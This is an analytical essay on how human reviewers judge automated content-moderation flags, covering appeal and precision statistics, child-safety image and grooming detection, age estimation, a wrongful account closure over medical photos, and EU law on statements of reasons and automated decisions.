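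People in the first experiment failed to find what they were looking for, while those in the second saw it but began to classify it differently. A reviewer who scans a long video for one forbidden frame is in the first situation, and she will probably miss a larger share of violations if they are rare. A reviewer who reads two-line insults is closer to the second. After a week with few violations, she may start to remove remarks that she would have allowed the week before.

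Feedback also affects how readily people report a rare target. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions*, found that people who learned after each answer whether they had been right became more reluctant to report one, while those who received no feedback became more willing. Many reviewers hear about only a few audited posts, long after judging them. This is closer to no feedback, so they may be more prone to widening the category on borderline posts. None of these experiments involved content reviewers, and people applying a policy's written definitions may judge more consistently than people deciding what counts as "blue".

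The violation rate that matters is the one in the reviewer's own queue, which depends largely on the detector's threshold. In the earlier example of 10 million images, 8% of the flags were correct at the lower threshold and 41% at the higher one. In a queue where 90% of flags are correct, harmless posts are rare, and a reviewer may stop looking for the details that make a post harmless, such as quotation marks.

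Some of the extra misses in a low-precision queue result from sound decisions. If 8% of flags are correct, and missing a violation is as bad as removing a harmless post, a reviewer should confirm a flag only when the post looks at least 11.5 times as typical of violations as of harmless posts (0.92 / 0.08). If missing a violation is 11.5 times worse, she should confirm whenever the post looks more typical of violations than of harmless posts. Most policies don't specify how much worse one mistake is than the other, so reviewers have to guess.

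### What appeals can measure

EU users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems under the Digital Services Act, and about 30% of those decisions were reversed, according to the European Commission. This figure is not an error rate for all decisions, because people choose whether to appeal, and those who feel wronged are presumably more likely to do so.

If a share e of removals are wrong, and people appeal a share w of the wrong removals and a share c of the correct ones, then, assuming that every appeal ends in the right verdict,

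reversal rate = e × w / (e × w + (1 − e) × c).

Suppose 10% of removals are wrong and people appeal 10% of the correct ones. If they appeal 60% of the wrong ones, the reversal rate is 40%. If they appeal only 20% of the wrong ones, perhaps because the form is hard to find, the reversal rate falls to 18%, even though the platform is no more accurate.

Counting reversals as a share of all removals gives much smaller numbers. In the first quarter of 2026, TikTok removed about 3.6 million videos in Egypt and restored about 146,000 (4%) after appeals, according to figures in Identity Magazine's *TikTok Strengthens Platform Safety Across MENA* (2026). In Saudi Arabia, it restored about 5%. If TikTok decided the appeals correctly, these are minimum error rates, because many people whose videos it wrongly removed will not have appealed.

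Independent dispute bodies overturn platforms' decisions even more often. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, they did so in 52% of resolved disputes, in a period when they reviewed more than 1,800 cases. One of these bodies, the Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases it could examine between April 2025 and March 2026. These figures come from its transparency report, as summarised in the German netzpolitik.org article *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*.

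In the disputes it decided, the Centre judged that platforms should have removed 63% of the reported posts they left up and kept 52% of the content they removed. It rejected 65% of the removals for restricted goods, the category that covers the tablets post. Few disputes reach this stage, though, and more than 1,000 of the hate-speech cases came from civil-society groups, which probably pick cases they expect to win.

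In over 7,000 further cases, the user won by default because the platform did not hand over the disputed content. Counting those cases as reversals would give a rate of about 88%, which could be misleading. For example, Meta supplied the necessary material in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible complaints about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and the Centre sided with the user in only about a third of the cases it could examine.

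None of these rates measures a single reviewer's errors. Software may have made the first decision, or one reviewer may have made it and another upheld it on appeal. Most appeals also concern removals, so they reveal little about the violations that reviewers let through.

### What precision figures leave out

Precision estimates avoid self-selection because the platform draws the sample. Meta put its worldwide precision in the third quarter of 2025 at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, counting all removals. *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, puts wrong removals that quarter at more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. In its EU report for the second half of the year, Meta gave precision figures of 96% and 97% for its automated systems. The figures cover different regions and kinds of decision,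 so they may all be right, but someone could easily quote whichever pair suited their argument.

The EU figures also include accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, and recall. Together with precision, these make it possible to work out what share of the tested items were violations. With accuracy A, precision p and recall r, that share is

b = (1 − A) / ((1 − r) + r × (1 − p) / p).

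Applied to the values that Trujillo and colleagues collected, the formula gives very different results:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| Pinterest | 92.0% | 96.0% | 93.0% | 74% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% | 145% |

YouTube's software missed 99.85% of violations but was still almost 99% accurate, because nearly everything in its sample was harmless. Snapchat's three values can't all describe the same set of items, because together they imply that violations made up more than 100% of it. They may be averages over different countries or policies.

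TikTok's pool seems to have consisted almost entirely of violations. This fits the company's claim, reported by Social Media Today, that its automated systems dealt with 93.8% of violating content without human review. If the total includes only violations that somebody eventually found, the recall figure leaves out every video that both the software and the reviewers missed. TikTok also says that 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". The reliability of that figure depends on whether the people who confirmed the decisions could see the software's decision first.

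All of these figures are for software. To get comparable figures for reviewers, a platform could draw 400 flags that its reviewers had confirmed and 400 they had rejected, remove the labels, and have three experienced people judge each post independently. It would count posts on which the three disagreed separately, as matters of opinion. If about 10% of the verdicts in either group were wrong, the estimate for that group would be accurate to within about three percentage points. At 18 seconds a post, the judging would take about twelve hours in total.

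## Reviewing child-safety flags

If a reviewer gets the tablets post wrong, a man loses an advert or a few pills change hands. If she wrongly confirms a child-safety flag, an innocent person can lose his account and come under police investigation. If she wrongly rejects one, a child may stay with an abuser. What she has to find out depends on whether the software flagged a known image, a new image or a conversation:

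| Flag | What the software supplies | What the reviewer has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Known image | An entry on a hash list, with its label | That the match is right and somebody classed the listed file correctly |
| New image | A score | That the person is under 18, that the image is sexual, and that no innocent context explains it |
| Conversation | A user or passage that resembles past cases | Who is a child, who is an adult, and where the exchange is heading |

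### Known images

False matches by pure chance are practically impossible. PDQ, a fingerprinting method from Meta that OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* lists for developers, reduces a picture to 256 bits. Meta's documentation suggests counting two pictures as a match if at most 31 bits differ. Two random fingerprints differ in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 8, so 31 is about twelve standard deviations below the average. When PDQ does match two different pictures, it is probably because they look alike once shrunk and blurred, or contain very little detail.

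A reviewer could settle most doubts about a match by comparing the uploaded picture with the one originally hashed, but she usually can't do that with CSAM. Hash lists contain fingerprints, not pictures, and possessing the pictures is a crime in most countries. She can only check whether the uploaded file fits the label on the list. US companies and NCMEC often use a two-part label, with a letter for a child before puberty (A) or after its onset (B), and a number for a sex act (1) or sexualised nudity (2). If the label is A1 and the file shows a landscape, the match is wrong. If the label is B2 and the file shows someone who could be 17 or 22, she can see what an earlier reviewer decided, but not why.

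What a match means also depends on which list the entry is on. According to OpenAI's guidance for developers, NCMEC offers separate lists of known CSAM, exploitative content and AI-generated CSAM, so a match doesn't always mean the file is a known photograph of abuse. The lists probably differ in quality too. An outside audit of NCMEC's own CSAM list by the contractor Concentrix found that 99.99% of the files it checked met the US legal definition. Companies also add files themselves. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes matching uploads against files flagged by its own child-safety team, as well as a vetted library from Thorn, a non-profit that builds detection tools. If a company's reviewer misjudges a file and adds it to the list, the next reviewer may treat a match with that file as confirmation.

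Once the match and the label are confirmed, the reviewer has grounds to remove the image, even if the person shared it to condemn it. With the armed group's propaganda film, she also needed to know whether the person posting it was praising the group or documenting a killing. A person's purpose in sharing CSAM does affect how we should judge them, but a correct hash match is much weaker evidence about the person than about the file. In 2021, Facebook published an analysis of 150 accounts it had reported to NCMEC for sharing such material, and estimated that more than 75% of these people had no malicious intent. Many had shared it out of outrage or as a tasteless joke.

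### New images

When an image is new, nobody has established the person's age or judged whether the picture is sexual, and the software usually combines both judgments in one number. *CSAM Detection*, Hive's documentation for a commercial classifier made with Thorn, describes a score from 0 to 1 for each class, and the scores add up to 1. Google's Content Safety API, another widely used tool, returns a priority for review.

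A classifier might give the same score of 0.5 to two pictures that are uncertain for different reasons. The first is plainly sexual, but the woman in it could be 17 or 20, so the reviewer mainly has to judge age. The second plainly shows a two-year-old, but could be either a sexualised picture or a bath-time snapshot, so the reviewer has to judge how the picture presents the child and why someone took it. The reviewer can't tell from the score which of these problems she has.

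Separate scores for age and sexual content would help, but they wouldn't include context from outside the image. That context may decide the case, for example if a doctor requested the photograph or it belongs to a family's holiday album.

### OpenAI's classifier

OpenAI released a new classifier for such images on 16 November 2026, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. It is free to approved organisations and returns a risk score and a signal that an image may be AI-generated. That signal could help investigators decide whether there is a real child to look for, but it doesn't show whether the image breaks OpenAI's policy, which also forbids AI-generated CSAM.

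OpenAI says that people must still review the results, according to UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material*. An organisation can get access only if it has a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls a detection signal "only the beginning", because an organisation also needs trained reviewers, records of their decisions and a working channel for reports. (ROOST makes free safety software, including a review tool that connects to the classifier, and is a partner of OpenAI.)

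According to Newsroom America's summary of the announcement, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated from an evaluation on user-uploaded images that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Images flagged by the classifier were about twice as likely to contain abuse as those flagged by the existing tool.

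UA.News, citing The Hill, says instead that the tool *falsely* flags 48% fewer images. The first reading, that it flags 48% fewer images overall, fits the arithmetic better. Suppose the old tool flagged 10,000 images, of which 4,000 were abusive. If the new one flags 5,200 and finds the same 4,000, the share of correct flags rises from 40% to 77%, a factor of 1.9. If only the 6,000 false flags fall by 48%, 3,120 remain and the share rises to 56%, a factor of 1.4. The second reading comes close to "twice as likely" only if nearly all of the old tool's flags were wrong. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) says the 48% figure comes from tests by partners, but the summary of OpenAI's post gives it as the company's own estimate.

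The best-known figure from the partners comes from fal, a company that hosts image- and video-generating models, where reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports the figure without mentioning that it covers only high-confidence flags. Precision on all flags would normally be lower. The remaining 28% may not all be false alarms, since some of those images could have been known CSAM or have broken another rule. Another partner, invideo AI, said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but this can't be compared directly with fal's result because the two companies measured different outcomes.

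Neither result would necessarily hold for a service that stores family photographs, where innocent pictures of undressed children are common. According to ROOST, the classifier's documentation warns that precision on real traffic can differ from precision on a test set in this way.

The model card that OpenAI (2026) published with the classifier appears to be the first for a tool of this kind. As recently as April 2026, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) complained in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that no one could say how well child-safety algorithms worked. Testing them is hard because the law allows few people to handle the necessary images. OpenAI used past cases held by NCMEC for its test.

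Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that, according to the card, the main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. At those rates, it would miss about 387 of every 1,000 abusive images of Black children, compared with 97 to 155 for the other groups. Rodriguez and colleagues, who include ROOST's Camille François, praise OpenAI for disclosing the gap and expect similar gaps in other companies' classifiers.

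A reviewer can't discover from her queue that the classifier is weaker on Black children, because the images it misses never reach her. A middling score on a picture of a Black child may also reflect this weakness rather than anything ambiguous in the picture. The classifier is also weaker on the youngest children, according to ROOST. People can judge the age of the youngest children most easily, so for these pictures a reviewer should rely less on the score and more on her own judgment. OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video.

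### Judging age

People are much less reliable when judging images of teenagers. In *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2019) and a 2021 follow-up, the psychologist Juliane Kloess and her colleagues studied British police analysts who classify child sexual abuse images. The analysts judged whether images were indecent and explained their decisions. They had the most trouble with people who had reached puberty but might not be 18, and with pictures that showed no sexual activity, where the decision depended on pose, clothing or setting. Both studies used only a handful of analysts, so they are better evidence of where trained people disagree than of how often.

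People with medical training also misjudge age from photographs. *The difficult issue of age assessment on pedo-pornographic material* (Cattaneo et al., 2009) reports that specialists mistook many young-looking adult women in legal pornography for minors. Some investigators and reviewers have used the Tanner stages, a five-step scale of physical development in puberty, to estimate age. James Tanner, the paediatrician who devised the scale, wrote with Arlan Rosenbloom in 1998 that this was a misuse. The scale was designed to check whether a child of known age was maturing normally, and people pass through the stages at very different ages.

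Police analysts may also have other pictures from the same device, dates, messages and sometimes the child's name. A platform's reviewer often has only one picture and the account it came from. When she can't tell whether the person pictured is a minor, she needs a rule, and platforms have chosen opposite ones. In March 2022 Michael Keller reported in the New York Times that Facebook had instructed reviewers in its training material to "err on the side of an adult". Meta's head of safety, Antigone Davis, confirmed the policy and defended it by citing the harm a false report can do. Apple, Snap and TikTok told the newspaper they reported sexual images when the age was in doubt.

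Suppose a reviewer's age estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years, and she feels unsure whenever her estimate falls between 16 and 20. She reviews 1,000 sexual pictures of 20-year-olds and 20 of 16-year-olds.

| Rule when unsure | 16-year-olds recognised as minors (of 20) | 20-year-olds reported as minors (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat as an adult | 10 | 23 |
| Treat as a minor | 19 or 20 | 23 + 477 = 500 |

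Reviewers who follow the first rule miss half of the children. Those who follow the second find nearly all of them, but report 25 adults for every child. The choice of rule makes hardly any difference for a 12-year-old, because a reviewer would put the child's age at 16 or more only about once in 44 cases. A platform's rule for doubtful ages therefore mainly affects older teenagers and young adults, and a reviewer learns nothing about a person's age by following it. She should write that she couldn't tell the person's age and applied the rule. If she writes only "minor", the next person to read the file will think she had determined that the person was a minor.

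Generated images add a further difficulty because the person in them has no actual age. Reviewers can judge only how old the person looks, and no later investigation can correct their estimate.

### The photographs for the doctor

In August 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times on the best-documented case of a reviewer wrongly confirming a flag, one in which nobody doubted the child's age. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco, whom she called Mark, noticed that his small son's genitals were swollen and painful. It was a Friday night during the pandemic, so his wife arranged a video appointment for the next morning. A nurse asked the parents to send photographs beforehand for the doctor to review. They took some on Mark's phone, and his wife uploaded them to the clinic's messaging system. The doctor diagnosed an infection and prescribed antibiotics, which cured it.

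Mark's phone had automatically copied the photographs to his Google account. Google's classifier flagged them as possible new CSAM, and a reviewer confirmed the flag. Two days after he took the photographs, Google disabled the account over "harmful content" that might be illegal. He lost his emails, contacts and years of family photographs. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his mobile provider.

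Mark appealed and explained the infection. Google rejected the appeal without giving a reason. Its staff had also searched the rest of his account and flagged a six-month-old video of a young child in bed with an undressed woman. Mark no longer had access to the video, but thought it must show his wife and son on a private morning at home. Google reported him to the CyberTipline, and the San Francisco police investigated. The investigator looked through Mark's data and concluded that no crime had occurred. He had tried to reach Mark, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned of all this from a letter in December 2021. He sent Google the police report, but Google still wouldn't restore his account.

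The reviewer did not know that a nurse at a clinic had asked for the photographs the day before. She and the classifier were both right that the photographs showed a naked child at close range, but they would have looked the same whoever had taken them and for whatever purpose. Knowing about the request would have given her an ordinary medical explanation for the features that made them look suspicious.

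Google's reviewers apparently considered a medical explanation. Claire Lilley, then Google's head of child-safety operations, told Hill that they had seen no rash or redness. But Mark was concerned about swelling, which a reviewer who has never seen the child may not recognise. The reviewers seem to have treated the absence of a rash as evidence against him, though it was very weak evidence.

Google had good reason not to clear Mark on his word alone, since an abuser could also claim to be taking photographs for a doctor, but that didn't justify leaving the claim unchecked. If anyone had asked him before Google closed the account, Mark could easily have supplied a copy of the nurse's message or a note from the clinic, which would have been much harder to fake than a story. It is less clear whether Google would have accepted this evidence, given that a police report did not change its decision.

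In the same month as Mark's case, another father, in Houston, lost his Google account after a paediatrician asked for photographs of his son's infection, and the police there cleared him too. Video appointments had become common during the pandemic, so parents were probably taking far more pictures of this kind than when Google released its classifier in 2018. The classifier's flags and the reviewers' decisions may both have reflected an outdated estimate of how often such a picture has an innocent explanation.

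### Conversations

A conversation may contain no single message that breaks a rule. The Star's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* (2025) gives the examples "how old are you?" and "where are you from?", which children on a gaming platform ask each other all the time. The questions mean something different if an adult asks them and then, over the next two weeks, asks whether the child's parents read her messages and suggests moving to another app.

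Roblox (2025) built a system called Sentinel to find patterns of grooming, in which an adult gradually wins a child's trust to abuse the child. InfoQ's *Roblox Open-Sources AI System to Detect Conversations Potentially Harmful to Kids* (2025) describes it as a library for very rare kinds of content, where an ordinary classifier has too few examples to learn from. Sentinel turns each message into a list of numbers and compares it with two indexes of earlier messages, one from harmless chats and the other from messages that Roblox removed for endangering children. ROOST explains that Sentinel then collects the weak signals from these comparisons over a rolling window of a user's recent messages and passes the pattern to a safety team.

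Averaging the signals from a user's messages would hide a few strong ones among many weak ones. Suppose a score of 0 means a message is equally close to both indexes, and a higher score means it is closer to the harmful one. One user sends 200 messages that all score close to 0.1, perhaps because he is a little rude. Another sends 190 messages that score 0 and ten that score 2. Both average 0.1. Roblox's published code therefore measures skewness, which is how far a set of values stretches to one side. The first user's skewness is about 0 if his scores scatter evenly, and the second user's is about 4.1.

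From the output, an analyst can learn that a user's messages have a tail that resembles past cases, but not how old anyone is or whether the ten messages went to one child over two weeks or to ten friends on one evening. Naren Koneru, who runs safety engineering at Roblox, told the Associated Press in 2025 that staff then look at the user's other conversations, friends and the games he has played. The analyst needs this extra information, which is far more than a reviewer gets from one post and a label. Reading 200 messages of ten words each takes more than eight minutes at 240 words a minute, while Snapchat's reviewers spent 18 seconds on a post.

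The reviewer first has to work out the ages of the people involved. People often give false ages when they sign up, and platforms that estimate age from a face can misjudge teenagers, as people can. The same messages might come from a 30-year-old stranger, a 14-year-old with a crush or an older cousin. Then she has to follow the order of events. A question about parents is more worrying if it comes after flattery and before a request for secrecy than if the two are arranging a lift. If the conversation moves to another app, she may see only its innocent beginning. Companies share some signals about such cases through Lantern, a programme of the Tech Coalition, an industry group.

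The evidence is spread over many messages, so highlighting the worst of them could mislead the analyst. A dated sequence of perhaps six messages would help her more, with notes on each sender's likely age and what each message adds, such as a question about age or a move to a private channel. If the sequence also included messages that count against the flag, it would give her a basis for judging whether the flag is right. But it would be her reconstruction of the exchange, and Sentinel might have flagged the user for different messages.

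Sentinel helped Roblox send about 1,200 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2025. Roblox's safety chief has said that 75% of the company's reports to NCMEC start with its algorithms rather than user complaints, according to S&P Global. Neither figure measures how many users the analysts reviewed and cleared, or how many groomers the system missed. Roblox designed Sentinel to produce leads for investigation, so a high share of false alarms would be acceptable as long as analysts have time to reject them.

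Conversations with a chatbot raise other questions, since only one of the parties is a person. OpenAI has described users who upload CSAM and ask for a description, and others who try to draw the model into sexual role-play or stories about minors. Its policy forbids such fiction, so a flag is still valid if the user says "it was only a story". But a user seeking help for abuse he suffered as a child may use many of the same words. Confusing the two is like confusing a victim who quotes the insults she received with the person who sent them, but the harm is much greater. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance on how AI systems should respond to such disclosures.

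### Wrongly suspended accounts

In July 2025 the BBC reported on three Instagram users whom Meta had permanently banned for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. All three denied it, and Meta restored their accounts after the BBC's journalists raised the cases with its press office. More than 100 other people told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them, though not all for child sexual exploitation, and over 27,000 signed a petition that blamed automated moderation and a useless appeals process. The users described sleepless nights and the fear that someone would find out about the accusation.

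These reports show that wrong suspensions happened, but not how often. People who broke the rules also complain, and the BBC could not see the flagged content. Where the mistakes arose is also unclear. Software may have closed the accounts alone, a reviewer may have confirmed a bad flag, or someone may have misread the material on appeal. The Appeals Centre Europe couldn't settle the matter either, because Meta rarely gave it the material needed to judge suspended accounts, and the published figures don't separate child-safety cases from the rest.

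A suspension can also spread from one account to others. In the same month as the BBC's report, Meta announced that it had removed about 135,000 Instagram accounts for sexualised comments on, or requests to, accounts that featured children. It removed another 500,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts because they were linked to the first group. A link may be good evidence if an offender opens a second account, but it isn't grounds for removal on its own, and if the first decision was wrong, every linked decision is wrong too. A reviewer handling an appeal from a linked account may find nothing wrong in that account, so she would have to go back to the original flag.

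Under OpenAI's newest measure, a person flagged by mistake for the first time would lose a day of access instead of years of photographs. Since November 2026, when ChatGPT detects an attempt to find abusive material, it can show a warning, remove the conversation, pause the user's access for 24 hours and direct them to specialist help. Newsroom America reports that repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities.

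Repeated flags are weaker evidence of guilt than they seem, because false flags don't fall on people at random. If they did, and each harmless user had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting one in a year, a second would be very rare. But a survivor who writes about his childhood every week, or a parent who keeps sending a doctor pictures of the same rash, can trigger the same false flag each time. A reviewer who sees three earlier flags on such an account has to check whether anyone ever looked at the content that triggered them, because otherwise she may count one repeated error as four separate pieces of evidence.

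## What the law asks a reviewer to be able to say

A reviewer's verdict can reach a user who has lost an account, a regulator who wants to know whether people really control the software, or a police officer deciding whether he may open a file. European and American law entitle each of them to different information, and only some of it concerns why the software flagged the content.

### What users are owed

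The EU's Digital Services Act sets out what a platform would have to tell the man with the tablets if he lived in Europe. Article 17, which Prighter's *Statement of reasons* reproduces in full, applies to any company that hosts users' content. The company must send a statement of reasons when it removes or hides a post, stops payments or suspends an account because content is illegal or breaks its terms. For the tablets post, a good statement would look roughly like this:

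| Article 17 requires | For the tablets post |
|---|---|
| What the company did, and for how long | It removed the post permanently |
| The facts it relied on | The caption offers 20 tablets to anyone who sends a message |
| Whether it used software to find the post or decide on it | Software found the post and a reviewer decided |
| The rule, and why the post breaks it | The policy forbids private sales of medicine, and the caption is an offer to sell |
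| How to contest the decision | A complaint to the company, a dispute body or a court |

Most of what the act requires the company to explain is the ground for the flag, meaning which rule the post broke and why that rule applies. The label "restricted goods" is therefore not enough, because it only names the rule. The act requires much less about what caused the software to flag the post. The company must disclose that software found the post, but not which words or pixels raised the score.

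The requirement that the statement give the facts "relied on in taking the decision" might demand more. If a reviewer decided, those are the facts that persuaded her. If software removed the post without a reviewer, they can only be the facts that raised the score, so the company would have to state them. However, Article 17 covers automation in a separate paragraph, which requires the company to say only how it used it, and a statement has to be only as precise as is reasonably possible. A court would therefore probably accept a correct ground even if the software had reacted to something else. But this would let a company remove a post with a classifier and then have a language model write the reasons, citing facts that had nothing to do with the removal. Sekwenz and colleagues cite research on language models that write statements of reasons.

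Article 17 also covers only restrictions. A user who reported a post can complain if the platform leaves it up. But if software flags a photograph of a child and a reviewer clears it, nobody receives a statement, and the child will probably never know about the flag. The law also requires users who report illegal content to explain why it is illegal, but it doesn't require this of software, whose flag can consist of a label and a number such as 0.83.

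In a Dutch case, X restricted a user's account without giving proper reasons. In October 2023 Danny Mekić, an entrepreneur and privacy researcher, shared a news article on X about criticism of the EU's plans to combat child sexual abuse material. The article contained the term "child porn", and X's software flagged the post under the company's child-abuse policy, according to Out-Law News. X then made his account harder to find without telling him, and he learned of the restriction from other users. DSA Observatory's *The DSA's first shadow banning case* recounts that when he asked for an explanation, X took a month to reply with a general statement that it had automated systems for analysing posts that might be associated with child sexual exploitation.

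X hinted at the cause in its reply but gave no ground for the restriction. There probably was no ground, because the post only mentioned abuse material in a discussion of policy. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had violated Article 17 by hiding the account from search suggestions without notice. Golunova (2024) reports that the court also found a breach of Article 12, which requires platforms to give users a single point of contact.

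### Who has to answer a complaint

A user who disagrees with a decision has at least six months to complain to the platform for free. Under Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Internal complaint-handling system*, the platform must reply with a "reasoned decision". Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform must not make them solely by automated means.

It is disputed whether this requires a person to look at every complaint. The legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that it does not. They point to the word "supervision" and to the act's preamble, which says that complaint systems, rather than individual complaints, should be subject to human review. They also consider review of every complaint impractical, since YouTube alone removed 9 million videos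 and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and they argue that overworked reviewers would end up approving whatever the software had decided.

The practical argument is stronger than the textual one. Article 20(6) says that platforms must not take the decisions they send to individual complainants solely by automated means. If software answers a complaint and an expert later checks a sample that doesn't include it, it is hard to see what a human contributed to that decision. A court can use a preamble to interpret an article, but not to override its wording.

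Griffin and Stallman want a smaller, better-paid staff to study representative samples of decisions, and a person to review any decision that shuts a user out of a platform completely. They say this will work only if reviewers understand what triggers the flags. If software wrongly flags news reports about terrorism as recruitment, a reviewer who knows what triggered the flags can help engineers correct it. This is a good reason to tell reviewers the cause, but the act doesn't require it. A reasoned answer to the man's complaint could explain why the caption counts as an offer without explaining how the detector works.

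### When a score is already the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closer to requiring an explanation of what caused the flag. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The 2023 SCHUFA ruling (*OQ v Land Hessen*) by the EU's highest court, the CJEU, makes it risky for a platform to assume that it avoids this rule whenever a reviewer confirms the flag.

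A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's ability to pay. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

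The judges wanted to prevent a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA. The bank could not give her one either, because it generally would not have the information. A reviewer who sees only a post, a label and a score similarly lacks the information needed to explain the flag.

A reviewer who confirms 94% of flags removes flagged posts "in almost all cases", but unlike a bank that has only a credit score, she can read the post herself. Her confirmation rate alone can't show whether she reads the posts or leaves the decision to the detector. A court would need other evidence, such as how long she spent on each post or her results on planted flags.

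The effect on the user matters too. Having one advert for tablets removed is unlikely to affect someone as seriously as being refused a loan, but losing an account that holds years of messages and photographs might, as might being reported to the police. A system such as Roblox's Sentinel, which rates users by their messages, also resembles a credit score more closely than a detector that rates a single picture does.

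Another difference is that SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, and the court's worry about a gap in protection depended on that. A platform with its own detector controls both the score and the final decision, so a court could ask more directly whether the reviewer contributed anything. A platform that buys its flags from a vendor is more like the bank.

PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* stresses that national courts must establish case by case whether a score determined the outcome. Regulators have enforced the Schufa ruling mainly against lenders and credit agencies. According to datenschutz notizen, for example, the Austrian authority barred the credit agency KSV1870 in September 2025 from scoring a complainant for automated decisions without their consent. No court appears to have applied the ruling to a reviewer who routinely confirms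 moderation flags.

Data-protection authorities expect the Schufa judgment to reach beyond credit. On the day of the judgment, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information said in *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023) that whoever makes the final decision needs expertise, enough time, and the ability to understand and override the logic behind the software's proposal. Taken literally, this would require a reviewer to know the cause of a flag. But it is a regulator's interpretation in a press release, and the judgment sets no such standard for human review. The commissioner also acknowledged that people can often understand an AI system's decisions only while it is being developed.

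### The right to know the logic

If Article 22 applies, the flag can still be lawful where a contract makes the automated decision necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

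In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the EU court considered the case of a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court said she was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, how her data had actually been used to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

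In the tablets example, this would mean telling the man that his post would have scored below the threshold without "message me". That is a cause of the flag, and the platform can identify it by removing the phrase and running the detector again. The reviewer might not need to know this herself, since another team could run the test when someone asks. But if she handles the man's complaint, someone has to give her the result before she can pass it on.

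Courts have already applied the GDPR's information duties to moderation. A court in Ghent, Belgium, found that Meta had failed to disclose the existence of automated decision-making, its logic and its expected consequences, according to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*. Mekić also brought a GDPR claim against X, and the first court ordered the company to give him information about the automated decision. Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data* reports that in April 2026 the appeal court ordered X to give him extensive access to his data.

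For European users, the GDPR can supply part of what the Digital Services Act leaves out, though it covers fewer cases. A careful human review may take a removal outside Article 22, and the user then loses the special right to an explanation of the software's logic. This makes some sense if the reviewer reached her own verdict, but if she only approved the software's, the user gets neither a human judgement nor an explanation of the automated one.

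The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, suggests in draft guidelines that platforms searching for illegal content on their own initiative should avoid automated decisions with legal effects, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB issues guidelines on GDPR-DSA tension for platforms* (2025).

### What oversight requires

Neither of these laws specifies much about what a person must know for her review to be more than a formality. Levitina (2024) concludes in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that the GDPR and the EU's AI Act both fall short on the quality of human oversight.

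The AI Act is the more specific of the two. Article 14 requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and ignore or reverse it.

This is mostly knowledge about the system as a whole, such as its weakness in a certain language, rather than about the cause of a particular flag. A reviewer can also be aware of automation bias without resisting it. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, telling workers that suggested labels came from AI made little difference to how they used the labels.

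Platforms' detectors appear to fall outside Article 14. The act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, border control and some police work, but not content moderation. It does include software that police use to assess the reliability of evidence, so a tool that helps a European police force assess reports from platforms might have to meet Article 14, while the classifier that produced those reports would not. The duties for listed uses were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that summer postponed them to 2 December 2027.

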